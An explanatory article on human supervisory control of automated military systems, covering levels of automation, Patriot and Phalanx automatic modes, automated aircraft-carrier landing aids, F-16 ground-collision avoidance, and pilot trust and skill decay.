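# Human supervisory control of automated military systems: where machines outperform operators and why people keep authority over lethal force

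## What does it mean to supervise an automated military system?

In human supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, while the machine handles moment-to-moment control. A pilot using autopilot works this way, as does a soldier at the console of a missile battery whose computer tracks incoming aircraft and can launch interceptors. The arrangement is a lasting problem for armed forces because most still want a person to answer for a decision to kill, even though machines do some military tasks better than people and people are often poor at watching machines that seldom fail.

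Air defence was automated early. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army, begins with gun crews who found aircraft by eye and ear, put up a "curtain of steel" and fired at whatever threatened them. Missiles were too expensive to use this way, so commanders had to pick the best-placed unit to fire one or two at each attacker. From the late 1950s they used computers to track the battle, and later to recommend which unit should fire at which target. The Patriot missile system, which the army fielded in the early 1980s, has some of that decision logic built into the weapon itself. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, judged that engagements had become too short for crews to manage without this logic.

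### The supervisor's job

Supervisory control grew out of a problem in space flight. A signal takes minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so a controller on the ground cannot steer it by hand. The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed that people on the ground set the goals and a computer on board handle the movements. In Sheridan's formal definition, which Hawley and colleagues quote, the operators are "continually programming and receiving information from a computer" that connects through sensors and effectors to the thing under control. Sheridan's diagram has two computers. One runs the displays, gives advice and takes commands, and the other drives the equipment. The operator normally deals only with the display computer and learns about the outside world mostly from its screens.

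Sheridan gives the supervisor five tasks, and a Patriot crew does all of them. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of three. A tactical control officer and an assistant work the engagement console, and a third soldier runs communications. The first task is planning, which means deciding before a battle what to protect and against what. The second is instruction, which Sheridan calls "teaching" and which at this console means entering settings that fit the mission. While the system runs, the crew monitor it, dividing their attention among the displays. If it drifts or something abnormal happens, they intervene by sending new instructions or taking direct control. They also learn, which here means building a mental model of the system good enough to predict its behaviour in situations they have not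 yet met.

The tasks repeat at different speeds. The crew monitors repeatedly within a single watch, usually returns to instructing after an intervention, and uses the lessons of one engagement to plan the next. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) adds that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how well people planned and instructed beforehand. People therefore exercise much of their control over a weapon before any target appears.

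Hawley and colleagues suggest teaching soldiers to monitor and intervene early in their careers and to plan last. That puts fairly junior people at the console. Of the 29 Patriot soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed, the 15 operators averaged 2.9 years on the system, against 13 years for the eight trainers. The soldiers ranked eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, and put an incomplete understanding of how the system works first. This problem particularly affects monitoring, because operators must know how the system should behave to notice when it goes wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, ranked seventh, although the warrant officers who specialise in the system worried about it more than the others did. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison.

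### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan complained that laymen think of a system as either manual or automatic. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, introduced a ten-step scale that includes the levels in between. The table lists the steps in the wording that later writers settled on, slightly shortened, with an example from an imagined air-defence console for each.

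| Level | What the computer does | An air-defence console at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | The crew work from raw radar returns |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every track and every launcher that could reach it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows the most threatening tracks |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Marks one track to engage next |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Fires when the operator presses the button |
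| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Counts down and fires unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Fires, then displays the engagement |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Fires, and the operator must call up the record |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Fires, and reports some engagements |
| 10 | Does everything and ignores the person | Fires, with no report and no way to stop it |

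The real Patriot has two modes, both near the middle of the scale. In semi-automatic mode, roughly level 5, the crew make the firing decision. In automatic mode, the system engages while the crew watch and can stop it, which is roughly level 6, or level 7 when an engagement is over too quickly for a veto. According to Hawley and colleagues, crews ran Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic missiles in both US wars with Iraq. Sheridan calls switching between modes like these "trading control", since the crew hand a task to the computer and can take it back. In "sharing control", the person and the computer work on separate parts of the job at the same time.

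A single level of automation is a crude description of a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can have its own level. On a Patriot, gathering is almost wholly automatic because a radar does the searching. Analysis is also heavily automatic. The computer classifies each track, but the crew may have to identify an aircraft when the data conflict. The missile needs no operator after launch. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode mainly changes the level of the deciding stage.

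An operator at level 5 approves an engagement based on a classification the computer has already made. Hawley and colleagues attribute Patriot's friendly-fire attacks (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces), most of which happened in the 2003 war, to misclassified tracks. Requiring a button press before launch would not by itself have corrected these errors, because they arose in the analysis.

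### In, on and out of the loop

Policy papers usually describe supervision by where the person stands in relation to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and seldom mention level numbers. With a human in the loop (level 5 and below), the machine cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop (level 6), the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Level 7 is a weaker version, because the operator receives a report after each engagement and can prevent only the next one. Levels 8 and 9 have a nominal supervisor, but someone who must ask what the weapon has fired at is badly placed to stop it. At level 10 the person is out of the loop altogether.

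Whether a person is on the loop depends on how much time they have to intervene, as well as on the design of the console. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that everyone has a lag of about half a second between nerve and muscle. A veto window of half a second is therefore too short to use, and the operator also needs to read the display and think about it, which takes much longer.

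Writers also use the terms loosely. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an article on AI and nuclear warning, explains "human in the loop" as human supervision of AI outcomes, which could describe either a person with a veto or a person whose approval the machine needs. If the operator of a weapon freezes, a system that needs approval will not fire, but one that proceeds unless vetoed can.

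Human authorisation is a person's decision to permit a use of force, given either for one engagement or in advance for a bounded set of them. An officer who puts a Patriot battery into automatic mode for a missile raid has authorised whatever the battery then fires at within its settings, even though nobody approves each shot. In that mode the battery comes close to being an autonomous weapon system, one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. According to an earlier army study cited by Drzymala and colleagues, supervisory control is effective when soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decision on firing. Automatic mode meets that standard only if choosing the mode and the settings counts as making the decision.

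### What people and machines each do better

Engineers have been drawing up lists to divide tasks between people and machines since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the report's eleven statements. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

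Fitts and his co-authors compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. The warning was sound, since engineers now build machines for pattern recognition and inductive reasoning. Other critics objected to comparing people and machines at all. In 1963 a researcher named Jordan accepted the facts in the list but argued that people and machines complement each other, so a designer should ask how the two will do a task together. Later writers attacked what they called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a piece of human work and leave the rest unchanged. In practice the person gets a new job, with new ways to fail. Hawley and colleagues describe a related flaw in giving the machine everything it can do. The operator is left with whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate, and those leftover tasks may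 not add up to a job that anyone can do.

de Winter and Dodou defend the list all the same, as a rough theory of why automation happens. People automate a function when the machine does it better. That seems right as history, and it is compatible with the critics being right about design.

Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they require. She borrows three categories from Jens Rasmussen (skill, rules and knowledge) and adds a fourth, expertise. A pilot uses practised skill to notice that the aircraft is off its height or heading and correct it within seconds. When a warning light comes on, the pilot relies on rules and looks up the procedure in the manual. When no procedure quite fits, the pilot needs knowledge to reason from a mental model of the aircraft and its surroundings. Expertise comes from having met many different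 failures, and it lets a person assess a bad situation quickly without comparing every option.

Tasks along this sequence involve increasing uncertainty, which makes them harder to automate. Skill-based control consists of measuring the difference between the actual and intended states and acting to reduce it. Given good sensors, a computer does this more precisely than a pilot and does not tire. Software can also follow if-then rules, but it must first select the right one, which again depends on what it can sense. Tasks beyond rule-following are harder to automate because an optimising program considers only the variables its designers included. Uncertainty can also make the same kind of task harder in one environment than another. Route-finding is rule-based for both drones and driverless cars, but it is harder for cars because they share the road with cyclists, while drones fly through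 mostly empty sky.

Her example of knowledge-based behaviour is US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines to birds after leaving New York in 2009. The captain judged that landing on the Hudson River was a better choice than trying to reach an airport, and all 155 people on board survived. No autopilot of the time could have made that choice. But the Airbus's flight computers trim the aircraft after a total engine failure and calculate the best gliding speed, which pilots find hard to hold, so automation also contributed to the landing.

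*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) applied the scheme to weapons. Cummings wrote that a drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base, as many countries' missiles already did, but could not yet establish from live imagery that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. Part of her evidence was an image-recognition program that was right 15.8 per cent of the time across some 22,000 categories of object. Such figures are long out of date, and AI systems now do much of the planning and problem solving that she placed beyond computers. Her ordering of tasks has held up better than her boundary between what computers can and cannot do. Sheridan had expected that boundary to move, and described supervisory control as a frontier that advances towards less predictable tasks as the technology improves.

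### Performing a task and having authority over it

The Fitts list and the skill-to-expertise ordering are both about performance, while the ten-level scale, as Cummings points out, mainly ranks who has the authority to make the final decision. Performance and authority are easy to confuse. Discussing functions that a system's "performance requirements" assign in advance, Hawley and colleagues write that it would be unacceptable to let a computer launch nuclear missiles without human consent, and unwise to give people complex calculations when a machine is available. The machine gets the calculations because it is better at them. Performance does not explain the need for human consent to a nuclear launch, since a computer could transmit the order faster than any officer and the objection would still stand.

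Parasuraman and colleagues think designers should sometimes keep a person involved even when doing so can reduce performance. Their reasons, as Hawley and colleagues report them, are practical: automation fails, the consequences may be grave, and operators who have stopped taking part lose their skills and their grasp of the situation. Better automation could weaken this argument, but it would not resolve a separate question that Cummings raises. She writes that whether a camera's image is sharp enough for an accurate decision is a technical matter, while whether a robot should be allowed to take a human life is a matter of ethics and policy. Even if a computer identified aircraft more accurately than a tired lieutenant, it might still have to wait for the lieutenant's permission to fire, and error rates alone cannot settle whether it should.

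## Does a jet take off from and land on an aircraft carrier better without the pilot's hands?

A successful carrier landing harms nobody, so a navy can choose between pilot and computer on performance alone. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, but most still fly the landing themselves. The best-measured improvement in landings came from software that changed what the stick controls.

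### Off the catapult

Plane & Pilot's *Making Traps* is a passenger's account of flying from USS Enterprise in an F/A-18, the Navy's main carrier fighter. The catapult tracks were about 250 feet long, and the launch took two seconds. Just before it, the pilot let go of the stick and gripped a pair of handles. Cummings, who flew F/A-18s in the 1990s before she became an engineer, recalls in George Mason University's podcast interview *Missy Cummings* (2023) that pilots had to show everyone on the ship that they were not touching the controls. She says the computer could fly the jet off the deck "just fine", and a pilot who joined in was likely to start an oscillation that nobody could recover from. She found this unnerving. In *Apex keynoter Cummings forecasts bright future for drones* (2017), Electronic Design's report of one of her talks, she jokes that having to hold the handles makes pilots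 feel treated like five-year-olds.

The computer can do this because the F/A-18 is a fly-by-wire aircraft. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings contrasts it with the A-4, the older jet she flew first, in which the stick gave her direct control of the ailerons and rudder. In an F/A-18, the stick only provides input to the computer, which works out where to move the control surfaces. The computer needs no stick input for a launch. The pilot sets the trim beforehand, and as the jet leaves the deck, the computer raises the nose to a preset angle and holds it there during the climb.

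A pilot who touches the stick risks pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections amplify the swings they are meant to stop. Cummings puts the lag between nerve and muscle at about half a second. If the nose bobs up and down once every two seconds, a push meant for the top of the swing arrives as the nose passes level on the way down, and drives it further down. The next pull is also late, so the swings grow. At altitude a pilot can let go and wait for the aircraft to settle, but a jet that has just left a ship is too low for that.

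Cummings says that "lots of people died this way". She told Physics Today that in her three years on F/A-18s an average of one person a month died, always because of a problem between human and machine. In a 2021 interview with the McKinsey Global Institute she gave the same rate and described all the deaths as training accidents. These are recollections, and she does not say how many of the deaths happened at launch or compare hands-on launches with hands-off ones. The case for letting go rests instead on the mechanics of oscillation and the Navy's own practice, which are reasonable evidence that a pilot's hands add risk in those few seconds, but not of how much.

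### The last eighteen seconds

Landing is harder to automate than takeoff because the jet has to meet a moving deck. After the Second World War, carrier landings accounted for nearly half of all naval aviation accidents, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. *What's it take to land on a carrier?*, a first-hand report on Navy trials at sea from the pilots' organisation AOPA, describes a jet approaching at about 130 knots while the ship steams ahead at 20. The landing strip is angled to the ship's course, so from the cockpit it also slides steadily to the right.

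The pilot turns in behind the ship and flies a straight approach of about 18 seconds, called the groove, while controlling glide slope, line-up and angle of attack. The glide slope is the descending line to the deck, at about 3.5 degrees. A set of lights beside the landing strip, nicknamed the meatball, shows whether the jet is above or below the glide slope, and the pilot corrects with engine power. For line-up, the pilot banks to stay over the strip's extended centreline. The pilot holds the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, at about 8 degrees, which keeps the speed right and the tailhook at the correct height.

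The jet's hook has to catch one of the steel wires stretched across the deck. Most US carriers have four wires and pilots aim for the third, while USS George H. W. Bush has three and pilots aim for the second. At touchdown the pilot goes to full power, because if the hook misses every wire (a "bolter") the jet must be able to take off again at once. A landing signal officer, an experienced pilot who stands near the stern, grades every landing and can overrule even a pilot flying by hand by ordering a wave-off if the approach looks unstable. The pilot must then climb away and try again.

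The three variables are hard to control together. Changing one affects the other two, as the Navy test pilot Brent Robinson explains in *GHWB Tests MAGIC CARPET* (Crimmins, 2015). Engine power is also awkward to use near a ship. A pilot who cuts power to descend faster may need it back immediately, and jet engines take time to speed up again, says James McCall, an air wing commander interviewed in *New Carrier Landing Tech Wows Pilots on First Deployment* (Seck, 2017). In the final seconds, the jet also flies through disturbed air behind the ship's superstructure. According to AOPA, pilots make 200 to 300 small corrections in the groove.

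Simple geometry explains why so much correcting is necessary. If a jet is too high but keeps its angle of descent, it lands too far along the deck:

landing error = height error ÷ tan(glide angle)

On a 3.5-degree approach, a jet that is one foot too high lands about 16 feet too far down the deck, because the tangent of 3.5 degrees is about 0.061. If the deck rises a foot as the jet arrives, the jet lands about 16 feet short. A steeper approach would reduce the effect of height errors, but the jet would hit the deck harder. At 130 knots, a jet on a 3.5-degree path descends at about 800 feet a minute. At 5 degrees, a one-foot height error would shift the landing point by only about 11 feet, but the jet would descend at nearly 1,150 feet a minute.

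The usual measure of accuracy is touchdown dispersion, or how widely landing points scatter around the aim point. If, for example, landing points followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 feet, 38 per cent of landings would fall within 20 feet of the aim point. Halving the standard deviation to 20 feet would raise that share to 68 per cent and reduce the share of landings more than 40 feet away from 32 per cent to about 5 per cent. The typical error in height would fall from about two and a half feet to a little over one.

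### Automatic landing by radar

Navy pilots have had a hands-off way to land since the 1950s. In the automatic carrier landing system, a radar on the ship tracks the approaching jet and a computer turns its position into commands for pitch and bank. An F3D Skyknight made the system's first successful landing at sea in 1957, on USS Antietam. The U.S. Naval Institute describes three modes. In Mode I, the system flies the aircraft all the way to touchdown. In Mode II, the commands appear on a cockpit display and the pilot follows them, with or without computer assistance. In Mode III, a radar operator on the carrier gives the commands and the pilot follows them by hand.

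Cummings says that the early automatic landings were "a bit sketchy" but that by the late 1990s the planes "always, always, always landed better than we did". She attributes this to computers responding faster than people, but offers no landing measurements. Her explanation fits her view that skill-based control is the easiest kind of work to automate. Fatigue may matter as much as speed, since computers don't tire. She recalls that the really bad accidents tended to happen at three in the morning, when an exhausted pilot came back from a mission in the dark.

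Although the automatic system lands jets well, pilots do not use it every time, partly because it depends on the ship. AOPA's reporter learned that the precision radar could be "finicky and unreliable", and that the link between ship and aircraft gives off signals an enemy can detect. The system also needs a much longer straight approach than a pilot does, which uses sea room that may be scarce in narrow waters and delays the other jets waiting to land. The U.S. Naval Institute agrees that automatic systems have worked well in bad weather but cannot bring jets aboard quickly enough. If a dozen jets are circling with little fuel, a system that lands each one more accurately but takes longer can therefore serve the ship worse.

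In a Mode I landing, the pilot supervises and must also be ready to take over, with very little time to do so. A jet descending at 800 feet a minute loses about 13 feet of height every second, so if the pilot needs two seconds to notice a fault and take the stick, the jet drops about 27 feet before any correction begins.

### Precision Landing Mode

The pilot still flies the jet when using the Navy's most successful landing aid, Precision Landing Mode, which its engineers called MAGIC CARPET. The Office of Naval Research's *Flight Control Software to Help Pilots Stick Landings Aboard Carrier Decks* (2011) describes the original idea, which was to tie the control stick directly to the aircraft's flight path. On a conventional approach, the pilot changes the jet's attitude or power and waits for the path to change as a result, whereas the new software lets the pilot adjust the path itself.

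The pilot presses a button while turning onto the final approach. Pushing or pulling the stick then makes the descent steeper or shallower while the jet's nose stays at the same angle. The computer does this mainly by moving the flaps, which change lift almost at once, so the pilot no longer has to wait for the engines to respond. Automatic throttles control the speed. Moving the stick sideways corrects line-up, and the computer adds the rudder and elevator needed for the turn. When the pilot relaxes the stick, the jet returns to a 3.5-degree descent path, adjusted for the ship's speed.

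*Navy ends carrier landings as a requirement to earn ‘Wings of Gold’* (White, 2025) correctly describes Precision Landing Mode as "not a self-landing autopilot", but press articles often treat it as one because the jet holds its path when the pilot lets go. 19FortyFive, for example, warns that autopilots can fail over a pitching deck, then gives a test pilot's remarks about how few inputs he was making with Precision Landing Mode. The software differs from such an autopilot in having no electronic connection to the carrier, so the pilot's eyes are the only means of checking whether the jet is heading for the right spot. If the pilot stopped looking, the aircraft would keep descending at 3.5 degrees towards whatever lay ahead. In Sheridan's terms this is shared control, because the computer keeps the aircraft steady on a path that the pilot chooses. Precision Landing Mode also avoids several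 drawbacks of the radar system, since it needs no ship's radar, sends no signal and does not lengthen the approach.

The first trials at sea took place on USS George H. W. Bush in April 2015. *First sea trials completed for MAGIC CARPET* (2015), from NAVAIR, the command that develops Navy aircraft, reports that two jets flew both good and deliberately poor approaches in varying winds. Crimmins adds that the pilots first landed without the software to establish a baseline. James Denham, the engineer who led the work, told Crimmins that switching it on was "like flipping a light switch", and that five pilots then landed in almost the same spot every time. Denham was more careful in NAVAIR's release, saying that the trial confirmed a lower workload "while maintaining or reducing" dispersion. He later put the reduction at more than 50 per cent, in a statement quoted in The National Interest's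 *Why Landing on a U.S. Aircraft Carrier Is About to Get Much Easier*.

A larger trial followed on USS George Washington in June 2016. According to U.S. Navy's *Magic Carpet Lands Aboard Washington* (2016), engineers had meanwhile adapted the cockpit display to a moving ship, since earlier versions assumed a stationary airfield. To test the software in difficult conditions, pilots flew on one engine, without automatic throttles, without the head-up display and with some flight controls degraded. The crew also moved the ship to vary the wind over the deck from 20 to nearly 50 knots. One pilot told Navy Times (2016) that he started an approach both too high and off to one side. He said that with the old controls the landing signal officer would probably have waved him off before he began, but he landed in the centre with half the usual corrections.

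The main figures are these:

| Measure | Conventional controls | Precision Landing Mode | Source and conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touchdown dispersion | ±40 feet | ±18 feet | AOPA, from Navy tests |
| Corrections in the groove | 200 to 300 | About 20 on first use, under 10 with practice | AOPA, from the Navy's programme manager |
| Missed wires | No figure for the same trial | 1 in 598 approaches | AOPA, 2016 trial with test pilots |
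| Boarding rate (approaches that end in a successful landing) | 92% | 98% | U.S. Naval Institute, citing one of the software's developers |

Fighter Sweep, an aviation site, reports that 66 per cent of the test landings were within 18 feet of the target, so "plus or minus 18 feet" is roughly one standard deviation rather than the limit for all landings. If the 40 feet for conventional landings is also a standard deviation, only about 35 per cent of those would have come within 18 feet, and the software would have nearly doubled the share.

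One miss in 598 is an excellent result, but test pilots achieved it, and a trial of that size is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.9 per cent. The boarding rate is a better measure for the fleet because it counts wave-offs as well as bolters. A rise from 92 to 98 per cent means that failures fall from eight in every hundred approaches to two. After each failure the jet must go round again, perhaps short of fuel, and another aircraft may have to refuel it. The boarding figure comes from a developer, so independent confirmation would help, as would details of the weather and the number of landings behind it.

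Ordinary squadrons also seem to have landed more accurately with the software. When the Bush deployed with it in 2017, McCall told Seck that the spread of touchdown points had fallen by about half. Wear on the arresting wires supported that claim. Jets hit the target wire so consistently that it wore out faster than the others and the crew had to rotate it. "We were statistically too accurate," said one squadron's training officer. Over two days on board, Seck still saw at least one bolter and several wave-offs.

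The strongest measurements show that a jet lands much better when the pilot has less to do by hand, but not that it lands better with no manual control at all. None of these trials compared Precision Landing Mode with a fully automatic landing under the same conditions. That comparison would be needed to determine how much the pilot's remaining manual control improves or worsens the landing.

### Landing by satellite

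The newer hands-off systems replace the ship's radar with satellite navigation. The Navy's version is the Joint Precision Approach and Landing System (JPALS), which all three models of the F-35 fighter use. Both the ship and the aircraft receive satellite signals, which the system uses to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the ship. Errors that affect both receivers equally cancel out, so the relative position is more accurate than either position alone. JPALS still needs working equipment on the ship and a link to the aircraft.

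The F-35C, the carrier model, has an equivalent of Precision Landing Mode called Delta Flight Path, and the two are easy to confuse. In 2016, Mike Shoemaker, the head of naval air forces, said that F-35Cs were tearing up the runway by touching down in the same place every time. He was praising Delta Flight Path, in which a pilot flies the jet. Seck reports that the Navy considered strengthening the runway or deliberately varying the landings.

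An aircraft with no pilot on board has to land itself or follow remote commands. In 2013 the X-47B, an experimental jet, used satellite guidance to make the first arrested landings by an unmanned aircraft on a carrier. Its successor as an unmanned carrier aircraft is Boeing's MQ-25A Stingray, a tanker that will refuel fighters in the air. The U.S. Navy had hoped to fly the first one by the end of 2025 but admitted a delay that December, according to Aviation Today (2026). The aircraft first flew on 25 April 2026. The military news release *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (DVIDS, 2026) describes the flight as the start of a "rigorous flight test program". The Navy approved initial production the following month.

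The MQ-25A is a nearly pure example of supervisory control. Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight* (2026) reports that operators in a ground station sent commands while the aircraft managed its own engine, guidance and flight controls. In October, during a sea trial of USS Ronald Reagan, a control station on the carrier connected to and controlled an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away, according to Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026). The trial tested the link between ship and aircraft but did not test landing. According to Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*, the precision-landing trials are still to come and the first production deliveries are expected in 2029. Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reports that in November 2026 Boeing and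 the Navy were preparing to send the aircraft to a carrier for the first time.

### Trust and lost skill

Pilots have been slow to trust automatic landing systems. A former Super Hornet pilot named Dietrich told Task & Purpose that her squadron commander forbade junior officers to use the automatic carrier landing system. 19FortyFive quotes a former pilot of the EA-18G Growler, a relative of the F/A-18, as saying that carrier pilots do not trust autopilots for landing. Some of this distrust is probably pride in a difficult skill, but the radar system was by several accounts unreliable and slow, so declining to use it was not necessarily irrational.

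Precision Landing Mode met much less resistance than the radar system. The test pilot Matthew Dominick was "still uncomfortable" with how little he had to do, but came to trust the software after flying bad approaches on purpose and seeing that it could handle them. On the Bush, the training officer who spoke to Seck knew of only one pilot in the air wing who did not love it, and that pilot had little experience with it. This is one enthusiastic officer's account, but the contrast with the radar system suggests that pilots accept help more readily when they can feel it working as they fly by hand. David Kindley, the Navy's programme manager, told AOPA that some military pilots see themselves as operating a weapon system and others are there to fly. Kindley was in the second group, and the software he had built let those pilots keep flying.

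Skill is a more serious concern, because a pilot who never lands by hand may be unable to do it when the software fails. In *Skill Acquisition and Decay in Aircraft Carrier Landings*, Panella, Roberts and Utterberg (2021) analysed about 571,000 landings by 1,713 pilots, which signal officers had graded between 1997 and 2017. Skill appeared to reach its lowest point as soon as 40 days after a pilot's last carrier landing, and the rate of decline was similar across types of aircraft. If that is right, occasional manual landings would do little to keep pilots ready for an emergency, and they would need to practise every few weeks.

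The Navy has instead made the software more dependable. In 2017 McCall still expected new pilots to learn manual landings, because Precision Landing Mode lacked full redundancy (back-up components that could take over after a failure). The Navy began fielding a redundant version in late 2020. According to NAVAIR's *Navy’s latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies*, this version works after failures and on one engine, new pilots train with it from their first day, and it cuts training requirements by up to 50 per cent. Panella and colleagues write that it removed any need for F/A-18E/F pilots to train in the old manual modes. In February 2021 a training squadron on USS Gerald R. Ford became the first to qualify new pilots with it (Stratchko, 2021).

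The Navy then changed flight school too. Student jet pilots used to make their first carrier landings before they received their wings, in the T-45, a trainer without Precision Landing Mode. The last students bound for F/A-18s, F-35s and Growlers to do so qualified in March 2025, a Navy official told White. Students like them now first land on a ship in the squadrons that teach them to fly their assigned aircraft. A Navy spokesperson attributed the decision to "increased technological capabilities in the fleet", according to Air Force Times (2025). In August 2025, international students and future pilots of the E-2 Hawkeye radar plane still had to qualify at sea, and some fighter students did so when a carrier had deck time to spare, according to TWZ's *Navy's T-45 Replacement Will Not Be Capable Of Making Carrier Landing Touch And Goes*. The exception for the E-2 makes sense because that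 aircraft will never have Precision Landing Mode.

The T-45's replacement will not land on carriers. Its students will fly practice approaches to an airfield and break them off before touching down. Sandboxx's *The Navy's plan for its next trainer jet shows how carrier aviation has changed* quotes this requirement from the Navy's request to manufacturers. Some evidence suggests that less is lost this way than traditionally thought. Panella and colleagues compared 134 pilots' grades for practice landings ashore in the T-45 with their grades for their first carrier landings in the F/A-18. The correlation was only 0.11, so the practice grades were almost no help in predicting the carrier grades. But students who landed very badly in the T-45 may never have reached the F/A-18, and their absence would weaken the correlation. The same records show students improving steadily with practice ashore,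 which is compatible with a low correlation between grades.

Whether redundancy can replace manual skill depends on the type of failure. The U.S. Naval Institute argues that an electrical failure bad enough to disable the landing software would make a manual landing impossible anyway. This argument is convincing for broken parts but less so for design errors, because back-up computers that run the same faulty program can all fail in the same way.

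Cummings described an accident of this kind to the McKinsey Global Institute. A fellow F/A-18 pilot was practising landings ashore when a warning sounded for one of the flight controls. He pressed the reset button, as the Navy had taught him. The software restarted and treated the rudder as centred when it was beyond its limits, and the aircraft flipped over and killed him. The accident report blamed the pilot. Cummings thinks the designers had set him up to fail, because the information that might have saved him was several layers down in a menu and he was alone in the cockpit with no time to look for it. More practice at landing by hand would probably not have helped much, because he did not know what state the computer had left his aircraft in.

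## In which other military tasks do machines outperform people?

Flight software can also save a pilot who has lost track of what the aircraft is doing. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that takes over when the plane is about to hit the ground. Machines probably outperform people at defending ships against missiles, fighting other aircraft at close range and guiding small drones through radio jamming, though the evidence is much better for some of these tasks than for others.

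### Avoiding the ground

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 per cent of F-16 deaths come from "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground, typically because the pilot is distracted or disoriented. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes the controls only when the path barely clears the ground, then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

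A simple formula gives the height a diving jet needs for this:

height lost ≈ speed² × (1 − cos(dive angle)) ÷ (g × (pull-up in g − 1))

A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 470 metres in a 5 g pull-up, even if its wings are already level. It is descending at nearly 180 metres a second, so without a pull-up it covers those 470 metres in less than three seconds. At 350 metres a second, the pull-up takes about twice the height.

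False alarms were the main design problem, because fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, and they had to sound it early enough for the pilot to react. They often went off when the pilot had the jet under control, so pilots learned to ignore them. An automatic system can wait longer because it doesn't have to allow for the pilot's reaction time. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not get in the pilot's way, then prevent collisions. The system therefore acts only after an attentive pilot would have pulled up. Defence Blog notes that it runs in the background without any action from the pilot and has an override.

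The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes what was then the fourth confirmed save, in which the pilot had passed out and could not act. The system activates late, which makes the count more believable, because a pilot that close to the ground probably would not have pulled up in time. A few of the 12 might still have done so a moment later.

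The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these collisions, which would prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. This is the developer's estimate, not a measured fall in the death rate. The system cannot avoid a mast that is missing from its map, or save a jet that is already too low or too slow to recover.

### Defending a ship

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves so that the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar. Radar waves bend slightly around that curve, which gives this rule of thumb:

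first sighting in km ≈ 4.1 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with heights in metres

If the antenna is 15 metres up and the missile is flying at 5 metres, the radar first picks it up at about 25 km. The table shows how long the ship then has. These times assume that the crew aims to hit the missile at least 5 km away, that the ship's interceptors average 900 metres a second, and that the crew or computer needs two seconds to judge whether a shot has missed.

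| Time after the missile first appears | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It hits the ship | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Last moment to launch one interceptor | 61 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Last moment to launch the first of two, the second only if the first misses | 51 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

Suppose the radar takes four seconds to confirm the track and an officer takes ten to identify it and approve the launch. The ship still has 47 seconds left to fire a single shot at the slower missile, but less than three for the faster one. It lost the chance of a second attempt against the faster missile long before the officer finished.

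The Phalanx gun is the last line of defence on many warships. It has its own radar and computer, and in automatic mode it searches for targets, assesses them and opens fire without waiting for human approval, at up to 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the missile and the outgoing rounds, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them together. The gun is effective only to about 1.5 km, which a missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers in 1.7 seconds. As with Patriot's automatic mode, the officer who switches on the mode authorises the firing in advance, and the crew have no realistic chance to veto a particular burst.

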